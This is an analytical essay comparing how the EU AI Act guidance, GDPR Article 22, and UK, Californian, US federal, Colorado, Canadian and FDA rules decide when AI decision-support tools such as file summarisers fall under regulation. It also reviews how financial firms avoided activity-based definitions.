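| Identifies discrepancies that bear on credibility | Asylum | High-risk | It evaluates the evidence |
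| Transcribes and summarises a conversation with a claimant | Benefits | Exempt | The case handler was there and can check it |
| Answers legal questions about a particular claim | Benefits | High-risk | The answers shape the decision |
| Transcribes hearings | Courts | Outside | It only records |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Courts | Outside | It organises material without evaluating it |
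| Suggests precedents that fit the facts | Courts | High-risk | It helps apply the law to the case |
| Drafts a judgment | Courts | High-risk | It interprets the facts and the law |
| Proofreads a finished judgment | Courts | Exempt, if covered at all | It leaves the content alone |

Most of these results follow from the idea that an exempt tool may rearrange or reproduce information but not evaluate it. Drafting a judgment is clearly not exempt, because the tool has to decide on the facts and a legal position, whereas a proofreading tool works on text whose content the judge has already settled. Recital 61, which explains the Act's entry on courts, similarly excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

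The examples also mean that tool C, which drafts the benefits office's decision letters, can fall outside the exemption even though the caseworker decides first. In an example about asylum offices, the Commission exempts software that corrects the grammar of a completed decision, but not software that formulates legal or factual grounds nobody had stated. Tool C would be formulating such grounds if the caseworker only clicked "refuse" and left it to compose the reasons. The vendor could keep the exemption by making the caseworker enter the reasons first.

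Some of the Commission's other examples are less convincing. It exempts a chatbot that answers a case handler's factual questions, such as the age of an applicant for healthcare benefits. If eligibility depends on age, the answer can decide the claim. The applicant's protection is that the handler must check the information, which takes seconds for a date of birth.

The chronology also involves more judgement than its classification implies. Suppose a tenant's letter dates a flood to early March, but the landlord's invoice for repairs is dated 27 February. A timeline tool has to decide whether the two documents concern the same flood and where to put it, and either choice favours one side. A tool that printed both dates with their sources would avoid the problem, but the example does not require that.

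The treatment of summaries in court is hard to reconcile with their treatment in asylum cases. The Commission places court transcription outside the Annex III list, but warns that the answer could change if AI goes on to summarise the transcript or select its key arguments. Yet a neutral summary of an asylum interview is exempt, even though the interview is also testimony on which a decision depends. The wording of Annex III explains part of the difference, since the entry on courts covers help with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and the entry on asylum covers help with examining applications. It does not explain why summarising testimony should be more suspect before a judge than before an asylum officer, who may be the first official to decide whether the applicant can stay.

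### Can a summary be neutral enough?

In the Commission's asylum example, the summary must not introduce anything the applicant did not state, assess the applicant's credibility, or link the statements to the law. A competent language model with careful instructions could usually stay within these limits. The requirement behind the exemption, that the tool should not materially influence the decision, is harder to meet.

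The draft relies on two ideas of neutrality, which give different results for summaries. The first is completeness. A tool that organises an asylum file is exempt if it does not rank the documents by importance or omit any, and a tool that extracts travel data from a phone qualifies because it provides every location record without preferring one to another. The second is the absence of evaluation, which the Commission applies to interview summaries. A summary cannot be complete, because its function is to leave things out. Deciding what to leave out also comes close to sorting statements into the useful and the less useful, but the reader cannot see which statements the software thought unimportant, as they could if it had labelled them.

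Suppose an applicant tells the interviewer that soldiers came to her house "in October, I think, after the rains stopped". The summary states that soldiers came in October, without adding anything or assessing her credibility or her case. A police document in the file places the raid in mid-November. An officer who reads the summary would see a contradiction, although the transcript shows that she was unsure of the month. The Commission counts highlighting inconsistencies as material influence, but this summary creates an apparent inconsistency without highlighting anything.

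Software can summarize one interview in many ways that are all accurate and free of evaluation. In clear cases, the officer would typically reach the same decision from any of these summaries. In close cases, some would typically lead to a grant and others to a refusal, so the software affects the outcome by producing one of them, however neutral its wording. The officer can remove this influence only by reading the whole transcript.

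This objection has good replies. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and the Commission states only that systems meeting a condition "typically" do not materially influence outcomes. An occasional close case need not defeat an exemption based on typical cases. A tired clerk writing a summary might also have dropped "I think", and if the tool replaces a clerk who made the same omissions, it leaves the applicant no worse off.

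The comparison with a clerk is the stronger reply, but it is not part of the draft's test, and it assumes that the office already worked from summaries. If officers used to read the transcript, the tool adds a step at which information can be lost. Software that tends to omit expressions of doubt also affects everyone the office interviews, while a clerk with the same tendency affects a few dozen applicants.

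By the draft's standard, a neutral summary qualifies when the officer also knows the source, as in the benefits example where the case handler took part in the conversation, but it does not reliably qualify when the officer reads only the summary. The provider seldom knows whether officers will also know the source. It can state in its instructions that they must read the transcript, but the exemption then depends on whether they do, which only the office can observe. The Commission could exempt summaries only where the deployer records that officers opened the source, or where a test with real caseworkers finds that decisions do not change with the wording of the summary. Even an accurate summary can mislead, so how often the summaries in use contain errors is a separate question.

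### Registration and the new dates

To challenge an exemption, an outsider has to know that a provider has claimed it, and the EU database is the main way to find out. In late 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments, the Commission proposed to drop the duty to register exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council refused. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 keeps the duty, and its preamble describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

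The regulation shortens the entry that a provider of an exempt system must submit. It deletes two of the nine items, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider must still name itself and the system, describe the system's intended purpose, and identify the condition it relies on.

The deletions save providers very little work, because they still have to write out their reasoning for the assessment they keep on file. The public loses more, because a claimants' association looking up tool B will learn that its vendor considers it preparatory, but not why, or which countries it is available in. An authority can still request the full assessment, but it needs a reason to pick one entry among many, and the vendor's grounds were the part most likely to provide one. Article 80 lets authorities use the database to choose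 what to check, so removing information from entries makes that power less useful.

The Act puts registrations for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section of the database that is closed to the public. The provider of an exempt tool that summarises asylum interviews must register it, but an applicant's lawyer cannot look up the entry.

The same regulation moved the start of the Annex III duties to December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, partly because the technical standards providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The exemption takes effect when the Annex III duties do. Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's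 *Article 80*, but authorities have little to enforce under it until the duties begin.

The new date gives providers another way to avoid the duties. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's regulation, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy before the date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor of recruitment software could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely without claiming any exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits office could use tool D for more than two and a half years after the duties begin before the Act requires anything of the office or the vendor.

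## How other laws decide when AI counts as part of a decision

The AI Act's duties for benefits software have not started yet, but since 2018 benefits offices in the EU have had to follow the rule on automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Britain and North America have their own rules. The laws differ mainly in how much of the deciding software must do before anyone has duties, with wording that ranges from "solely" at the narrow end to "assists" at the wide end. Tool B, which summarises a claimant's file for a caseworker, is a useful test of each law because a person always reads its output and makes the decision.

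### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and people who consent. Read literally, "solely" leaves out every system whose output a person considers before deciding. European data protection authorities rejected the most literal reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. They warned that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result.

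The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German company whose credit scores were in dispute. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision.

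The Court held that the score was a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling rests partly on the German court's report that lenders refused applicants with a poor score "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, describes this as the finding that made the score a decision.

The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people who face an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The lender would owe one, but it would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 this way. Dividing the work between two companies would create the gap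 even if nobody intended it.

The ruling keeps the word "solely" but places the decision at an earlier stage, when the score is calculated. A bank employee may well have considered OQ's application, but no person took part in calculating the score. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a law firm's commentary, says that in practice both the credit agency and the lender have to comply with Article 22. By the same reasoning, any fully automated input could be a decision if the people who receive it rely on it heavily enough.

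Tool D's risk score resembles SCHUFA's, and if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone it marks as high-risk, Article 22 probably applies. Article 22 is harder to apply to Tool B because a summary has no pass mark, so a claimant cannot show that a low result nearly always leads to refusal. The gap in protection is also smaller when one office holds the file, the summary and the decision, because the claimant can ask that office for all three. Even then, the office may be unable to explain why a vendor's model left out a sentence. To extend SCHUFA to summaries, a court would need evidence that caseworkers seldom look beyond them, and a claimant has little means of collecting it.

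In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more plainly when automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the word "solely".

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

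The new test writes into law what European authorities had left to guidance, and organisations can no longer avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. But Parliament also relaxed those rules. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided that they inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, including health data, so they would still apply to an office that fully automated sickness claims.

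Suppose a caseworker reads tool B's one-page summary, thinks about it for ten minutes and refuses the claim. Her involvement looks meaningful because she has authority and has used her judgement, but she has never seen the doctor's letter. The statutory wording, involvement "in the taking of the decision", mainly concerns the last step, and by then the tool has already shaped what she knows. The reference to profiling does not help much either, because a summary may not evaluate anything about the claimant. Ministers could use their power to settle the point, for example by requiring the decision-maker to have access to the evidence and enough time to read it.

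### How California narrowed "substantially facilitate"

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, has issued rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover any technology whose computations on personal information "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

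As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The test has an odd result for summaries. If a bank employee reads a summary of a loan application and then checks the application itself, she satisfies all three parts, so the summariser is outside the rules. If she reads only the summary, she has not analysed the other relevant information, and the bank appears to be deciding without human involvement even though a person made the decision. This is better than a test based only on whether somebody signed, because the result depends on what the employee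 reads. The weakness is that the bank judges what is relevant and keeps whatever record there is of what she opened.

The agency's November 2024 draft of the rules was broader. It covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The draft defined substantially facilitating as using the output as a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. Under that wording, a summary that an employee relied on might have qualified even if she also read the file.

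The agency dropped the phrase in spring 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the final text to Governor Gavin Newsom's request that the agency avoid stifling the industry. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that agency staff expected the revisions to cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million. They also expected the rules to no longer apply to 90% of the businesses that the earlier version covered.

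The change from "facilitate" to "replace" cannot explain all of that fall, because the agency also removed duties for businesses that profile people for behavioural advertising. Even so, the estimates show how much a definition matters. They include the savings to businesses that no longer have to comply, whether or not their tools are harmless, but not the wrong decisions that the wider draft might have prevented.

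California closed a loophole that the EU AI Act leaves partly open. After the California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules, a member of the public objected that companies might now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that does the work described, whatever its type. A vendor therefore gains nothing by placing a simple program, which Yew and colleagues call a "software veneer", between an AI model and the decision. The National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can be covered if it replaces human decision-making, and that an earlier draft of the rules gave the example of a spreadsheet that determines promotions.

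These rules would not protect a benefits claimant, because they apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and their list of significant decisions omits public benefits.

### "A principal basis" in US federal agencies

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets extra requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. A system can be high-impact even when a person oversees it.

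This is wider than the Californian test, because the AI's output may be a principal basis for a decision even when a person takes a full part in making it. The word "a" also allows for more than one principal basis, so a caseworker who gives equal weight to a summary and an interview could be relying on two.

How the memorandum applies to tool B depends on what caseworkers do with it. If they read little besides the summary, the summary seems to be a principal basis for their decisions. An agency could argue that the basis is the evidence and that the summary merely conveys it. That argument is weak whenever the summary omits something that would have mattered, because the caseworker then decided from the summary and not the file. But the agency judges its own software, so only its own officials need to accept the argument.

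The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for critical federal services and benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that a particular tool does not meet the definition. The Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum used broader wording for its list, which covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcomes of listed activities. A summary can significantly influence an outcome without being a principal basis for it, so the new wording probably made tools like B easier to leave out.

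### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado has moved in the same direction, but less far. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, its 2024 law regulated AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The definition included any content about a consumer that somebody used as a basis for the decision. A caseworker uses a file summary this way, so tool B was unlikely to escape the law unless it qualified for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

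The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. When Polis signed it, Elon Musk's xAI had a legal challenge pending that could delay it.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaces its 2024 law, covers software that "materially influences" a decision. The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase, "material influence", to decide whether a tool can be exempt. Under the Colorado definition, the software's output must carry more than trivial weight in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Under the 2024 law it was enough that an output could alter the outcome,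 which a regulator might establish by testing the software. The 2026 law requires that the output did affect the outcome, which depends on how a particular office used it.

The law's broad definition of an output seems to include summaries, but legislators excluded most of them through two provisions. Under the first, a tool that a person uses only for tasks such as summarising, translating or drafting information "for human review of administrative processing" is not automated decision-making technology, even if its summaries sway the reader. The second excludes the use of software to summarise information for human review, unless the software produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

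If the first provision excludes every pure summariser, the second is almost redundant for them. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so a judge might rely on the awkward words "administrative processing" to confine the first to clerical work. A summary used to decide a claim would then have to pass the second test and contain no influential inference. Until a court rules on this, the vendor of tool B can cite the first provision to argue that the influence of its summaries is irrelevant.

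Tool D's successor, the summary that ends with "points to check" in order of seriousness, has a weaker case for falling outside the law because it contains a ranking. That may not matter, because the law also excludes activities relating to technologies "used for fraud prevention", and a vendor could describe either version of tool D as an anti-fraud product. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, class such software as high-risk.

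Colorado's attorney general has to settle the details by rule before the law takes effect. Under the interim draft of 6 October 2026, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". This account comes from an opponent, Crenshaw, in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Organisations can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that the reviewer independently examined substantial information or consistently applied a fixed cut-off.

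Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy". The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a tool and a caseworker each independently get 80% of yes-or-no decisions right. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of cases) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%), so the presumption would apply to 68% of decisions even though the tool influenced none. If each is right 95% of the time, it would apply to about 90%.

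A presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. A claimant cannot know what the caseworker read, but the office can log it. The office could rebut the presumption if the caseworker had studied the file independently, but not if the caseworker had only skimmed the output, which is roughly the distinction the law needs. The drawback is that the office must keep these records for every decision where its staff and its software agree.

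Crenshaw would replace the agreement test with factors including the decision-maker's authority, understanding of the subject, independent review of relevant information and power to reject the result. Independent review is a real check, but an office can satisfy most of the other factors by writing a job description, so a test that relied on them would reward nominal human involvement. At the hearing on 26 October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer group, and two others pressed for stronger rules instead.

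The presumption hardly works for a neutral summary. A summary that recommends nothing is consistent with both a grant and a refusal, so the agreement test would be met either always or never. A regulator who wanted to catch influential summaries would need a different sign of influence, such as how often caseworkers opened the source documents.

In Colorado, human review does not by itself take a tool out of scope, whereas a Californian business that provides proper review before deciding is outside the rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer whose software advises against a promotion and whose two human reviewers check the result. The employer still has to tell the employee what part the software played.

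People in Colorado who receive an unfavourable decision can then ask for a meaningful human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. Under the August draft, the reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology to help, and refusing a review because of its cost would be difficult if the decision denied someone a basic human need. Somebody would then have to read all sixty pages of the worker's sickness claim. But she has this right only if covered technology influenced the original decision, so an excluded summariser would not trigger it.

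Even where the law applies, an honest mistake carries little penalty, much as under the AI Act. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 an organisation generally has sixty days to correct a violation if correction is possible. The attorney general need not allow this period for knowing or repeated violations.

### Canada's rule for systems that assist

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, has the broadest test of these laws for when AI counts as part of a decision. It binds federal departments and defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. A summary that an officer relies on would ordinarily count as assisting judgement, so it would be hard to argue that a Canadian version of tool B fell outside the directive. The directive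 originally applied only to services for the public, but a 2023 revision extended it to internal services, such as decisions about a department's own staff.

The directive's wide trigger is easier to defend because its duties depend on a system's impact level. A department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system a level from I to IV, and publishes the results. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Requirements for notice, explanation and outside review also become stricter as the level rises.

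This applies to software the sliding scale that Fox and Goldin discuss in tax law. A department gains less by relabelling a recommender as a summariser, because both remain in scope. It can still gain by answering the questionnaire optimistically, because each boundary between levels is a smaller version of the single line that other laws draw. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, but the answers are published, so outsiders can compare them with what they know of the system.

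The directive also has limited reach because it is the government's instruction to its own departments and does not bind private employers or lenders. A government may find a wide trigger easier to accept when it alone pays the cost of compliance.

### Advice that a clinician can check

The US exemption for clinical decision support software is built on a different idea. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

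- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

A recommendation is the clearest case for regulation under Colorado's law or the Commission's draft guidelines. But here, software can recommend a treatment and stay exempt if it shows its reasons. The same idea applied to benefits would exempt a tool that advised refusing a claim and linked each reason to a page of the file. It might regulate a tool that wrote a bland summary with no references, because the caseworker could not tell what the summary was based on.

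The condition rewards vendors for making software that people can check, but it concerns what the software makes possible and what the developer intends, rather than whether anyone checks. A doctor with forty patients may never open the sources. The FDA addresses part of this problem in its guidance, reasoning that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A caseworker with a daily quota is in a similar position, although benefit claims are not usually treated as emergencies.

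In January 2026 the FDA loosened the guidance. The 2022 version had favoured software that offers a clinician several options over software that gives a single answer. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that makes a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. More therefore depends on whether clinicians can and do check the basis for the recommendation. The developer is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

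General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme poorly. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter gave the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3 clinical scenarios, using prompts based on the FDA's criteria to keep the answers within the exemption. The models stayed within it on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave the specific, time-critical advice that the FDA treats as a device function.

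Both models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions more reliably, so the study is a poor guide to how often current chatbots would give device-like advice. It also examined only what the models wrote, not whether clinicians acted on it. The legal problem it exposed is more lasting. Whether software is a device depends largely on its developer's intended use, and the developer of a general chatbot can say it intends no medical use. The chatbot can then give device-like advice without being a device or needing the exemption. The same problem arises when caseworkers at a benefits office paste files into a general assistant. The FDA's reviewability test cannot help there, because no one has submitted the assistant to it.

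The table lists the tests from the narrowest trigger to the widest, except for the clinical exemption, which is last because it does not measure influence.

| Law | Wording of the test | A file summary that a person reads before deciding | What human review does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing; a score counts if others "draw strongly" on it | Probably outside, unless people rarely look beyond it | Takes the decision out of scope if genuine, except where SCHUFA applies |
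| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" | Probably outside if the reader exercises judgement | Takes the decision out of scope if meaningful |
| California, privacy rules | "Replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Outside if the reader also analyses other relevant information | Takes the tool out of scope if it passes three conditions |
| US federal, M-25-21 | Output is "a principal basis" for the decision | Covered if staff rely mainly on it; the agency judges | Does not by itself remove a tool |
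| Colorado, 2026 law | Output "materially influences" the decision | Mostly excluded by name; disputed if it contains an inference | Can help rebut a presumption of influence, and is a remedy afterwards |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed before it took effect) | Output is a "substantial factor" | Probably covered, as content used as a basis | Did not by itself remove a tool |
| Canada, federal directive | System "assists or replaces" human judgement | Covered, with duties that depend on impact | Required for the final decision at the two highest levels |
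| US, clinical decision support exemption | Professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation | Exempt if it meets the other conditions and the clinician can trace its sources | The possibility of review is a condition of exemption |

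## How financial firms avoided activity-based definitions

Most of these AI laws are too new for anyone to know how organisations will respond to them, but financial law has a longer record. Goodhart's argument implies that firms will cluster outside a regulatory boundary when being inside it is costly. The five episodes below show how firms got outside such boundaries, how much business moved and how long it took to fix the rules.

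### Banks that dropped half of the definition

In US law, a company that controls a bank is a bank holding company. In the 1980s, these companies were supervised by the Federal Reserve, faced limits on owning banks in more than one state, and generally could not own other kinds of business. A retailer that wanted a bank therefore needed one that fell outside the legal definition of a bank.

Congress had made this possible by trying to spare harmless firms. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covered every national bank, state bank, savings bank and trust company. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, this included industrial banks with limited checking services, which the Fed saw no reason to cover. In 1966 Congress narrowed the definition to institutions whose depositors had a "legal right" to withdraw money on demand. In 1970 it also excluded institutions that made no commercial loans.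 An institution now counted as a bank only if it both took such deposits and made commercial loans, so any firm could escape the definition by giving up one of these activities.

Gulf and Western, an industrial conglomerate, bought Fidelity National Bank in 1980. Fidelity had disposed of its commercial loans and promised to make no more, and in March 1981 the Fed agreed that it was not a bank under the Bank Holding Company Act. A furniture company and the fund manager Dreyfus followed, according to *Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), a fact sheet from Congress's audit office, the GAO. Established banking groups held back because they expected the Fed to stop them. In March 1984, the Fed allowed U.S. Trust, a New York group, to take deposits and make consumer loans in Florida. Firms had filed 53 applications for national nonbank banks by the end of that month. They filed another 388 in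 the next fourteen months, 348 of them from bank holding companies.

These firms gave up very little. Of the 388 applications, 58% were for banks without commercial loans, whose parent companies could usually lend to businesses through another subsidiary. The other 42% were for banks without demand deposits, which could offer NOW accounts instead. A NOW account works like a checking account, but the bank may require notice before a withdrawal, so the depositor has no legal right to withdraw on demand. Banks almost never require that notice. GAO thought the proposed nonbank banks looked much like full-service commercial banks.

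In 1984 the Fed tried to close the gap by regulation. It redefined demand deposits as those payable on demand "as a matter of practice", and it counted substitutes for commercial loans, such as buying a company's short-term debt, as commercial loans. Dimension Financial and other firms challenged the rule. Dimension wanted to open 31 limited-service banks in 25 states, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

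The Supreme Court struck the rule down in January 1986, without dissent. It accepted that NOW accounts generally serve the same purpose as checking accounts and that there was much to be said for regulating both. But Congress had listed particular transactions and had not written "functional equivalent", and the Fed could not treat a customary practice of paying on demand as a legal right to withdraw on demand. The Fed also relied on its statutory power to make rules that "prevent evasions" of the Act, but the Court held that this power applies only within the boundary Congress had drawn. An anti-circumvention rule for AI should therefore state that it extends the law's scope, because a general power to prevent evasion may not let a regulator reach a tool outside the definition.

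The *Competitive Equality Banking Act*, passed by the U.S. Congress in August 1987, closed most of the gap. Any institution with federal deposit insurance now counted as a bank, whichever services it had dropped, and the two-part test applied only to uninsured institutions. Firms from outside banking had told GAO that they wanted to offer insured products, so the new definition depended on the feature they least wanted to give up. Weisbach recommends drawing lines this way in tax law.

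Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, provided that the banks started no new activity and, after a year, grew by no more than 7% annually. The dispute then turned to what counted as an "activity". Proxmire (1988), who chaired the Senate banking committee, wrote to the Fed's chairman to complain that nonbank banks wanted to treat "accepting insured deposits" as a single activity, so that a bank with savings accounts could add checking accounts. Some argued that the condition on new activities only repeated the old ban on combining checking accounts with commercial loans. Proxmire called that argument "nonsense on stilts".

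Congress also exempted industrial loan companies in some states if, among other options, they took no demand deposits, so a company could still avoid the definition by not taking them. A later GAO review counted 1,002 exempt institutions with about 7% of the banking system's assets. Nearly all were savings and loans, whose parent companies the Fed regulates under another law. The other 57 held less than 1%.

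Some of this avoidance may have done little harm. The bank holding companies told GAO that they wanted to operate freely across state lines and that nonbank banks were an inefficient substitute. Many of the 348 applications were thus attempts to get around barriers to interstate banking, most of which Congress removed in 1994.

### Payday lenders that changed their licence

Ohio's payday lenders kept offering the same product but switched to a different statute. A 1996 law had let licensed check-cashing shops make loans of up to $800 for less than six months (Ohio court in *Insight Capital v. Williams*, 2022). In 2008 the state replaced it with the Short-Term Loan Act, which capped interest at 28%, limited loans to $500 and gave borrowers at least 31 days to repay, according to the newspaper report *Ohio justices* (Ludlow, 2014).

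The lenders registered under the Mortgage Loan Act instead. In December 2008 a chain called Cashland lent Rodney Scott $500 and required him to repay $545.16 two weeks later, an annual rate of about 235%. At 28%, the interest would have been $5.37.

Scott did not repay, and Cashland's owner sued him. Three tribunals in a row found that the 2008 law governed the loan, based on what the legislature had been trying to achieve. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in June 2014. The court system's summary, Court News Ohio's *Court Decides Payday Loan Case*, explains that the 2008 law required a licence for anyone making a "short-term loan" but defined a short-term loan as one made under that same law. A lender that never took the licence therefore never made a short-term loan, however small and short its loans were.

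By then no lender was licensed under the law. Justice Paul Pfeifer wrote in a separate opinion that "Not a single lender in Ohio is subject to the law", and wondered whether the lobbyists had been smarter than the legislators.

Other Ohio lenders split the loan between two companies. According to the Center for Responsible Lending (2015), an advocacy group, they posed as brokers arranging loans from a third party, under a statute written for credit services. The legal publisher Nolo explains that the stated interest stayed within a 25% cap, with a large broker's fee on top. Dividing the work between companies also left a gap in the SCHUFA case, but the Ohio lenders did it to avoid the cap.

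In 2018, ten years after its first attempt, the legislature passed a law that also restricted the brokers. The seller of tool D, the benefits office's risk scorer, could similarly avoid the stricter rules by selling the same software under a category with lighter duties.

### Credit that was free and short

Until July 2026, UK consumer credit rules did not apply to interest-free loans that a borrower repaid in at most twelve instalments over at most twelve months. The exemption suited dentists who let patients pay a bill in stages. Buy-now-pay-later companies, which pay the shop at once and collect from the shopper in instalments, could also use it by charging the shop a fee instead of charging the shopper interest.

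Unregulated Buy Now Pay Later lending grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, according to *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British consumer lending. Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026) reports 11 million adult users.

"Boundary gaming" is too harsh a description of some of these firms, which had no regulated product to disguise. The FCA acknowledges that interest-free credit can be a good deal, but some borrowers could not afford the repayments or did not understand what they had agreed to. Those risks barely mattered when small businesses used the exemption, but lawmakers had set no limit on how much one lender could lend under it.

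The first call to regulate buy now, pay later credit came in February 2021, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Buy now pay later* (2026). The government legislated in July 2025, and regulation began on 15 July 2026. Lenders must now check that borrowers can afford the credit, and borrowers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman. The FCA's *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)* lists fifteen firms that may keep lending under temporary permission, including Clearpay and several credit unions.

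The new rules cover third-party lenders, but a shop that offers its own interest-free credit remains exempt. A lender could have used that exemption by buying a sofa from the shop and selling it to the customer on interest-free credit, becoming the legal supplier. The drafters anticipated this, so the rules also apply where an arrangement with a merchant makes the lender the legal supplier. The rules still don't cover brokers or loans made before the start date.

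### Risk that left the books but stayed with the bank

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders first. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks needed $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans. They could avoid most of this requirement by using a *conduit*, a shell company that the bank managed but did not count as part of itself.

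*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how the conduit worked. The conduit bought loans and bonds due in three to five years. It raised the money by selling commercial paper, short-term debt mostly due within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted safe investments, so the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

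Capital requirements depended on the type of guarantee. A credit guarantee covered the risk that the loans would go bad, and it required as much capital as the loans themselves. A liquidity guarantee covered only the risk that buyers would temporarily disappear. In the United States, it required no capital at first and, from 2004, a tenth as much as a credit guarantee, or 80 cents for every $100 guaranteed.

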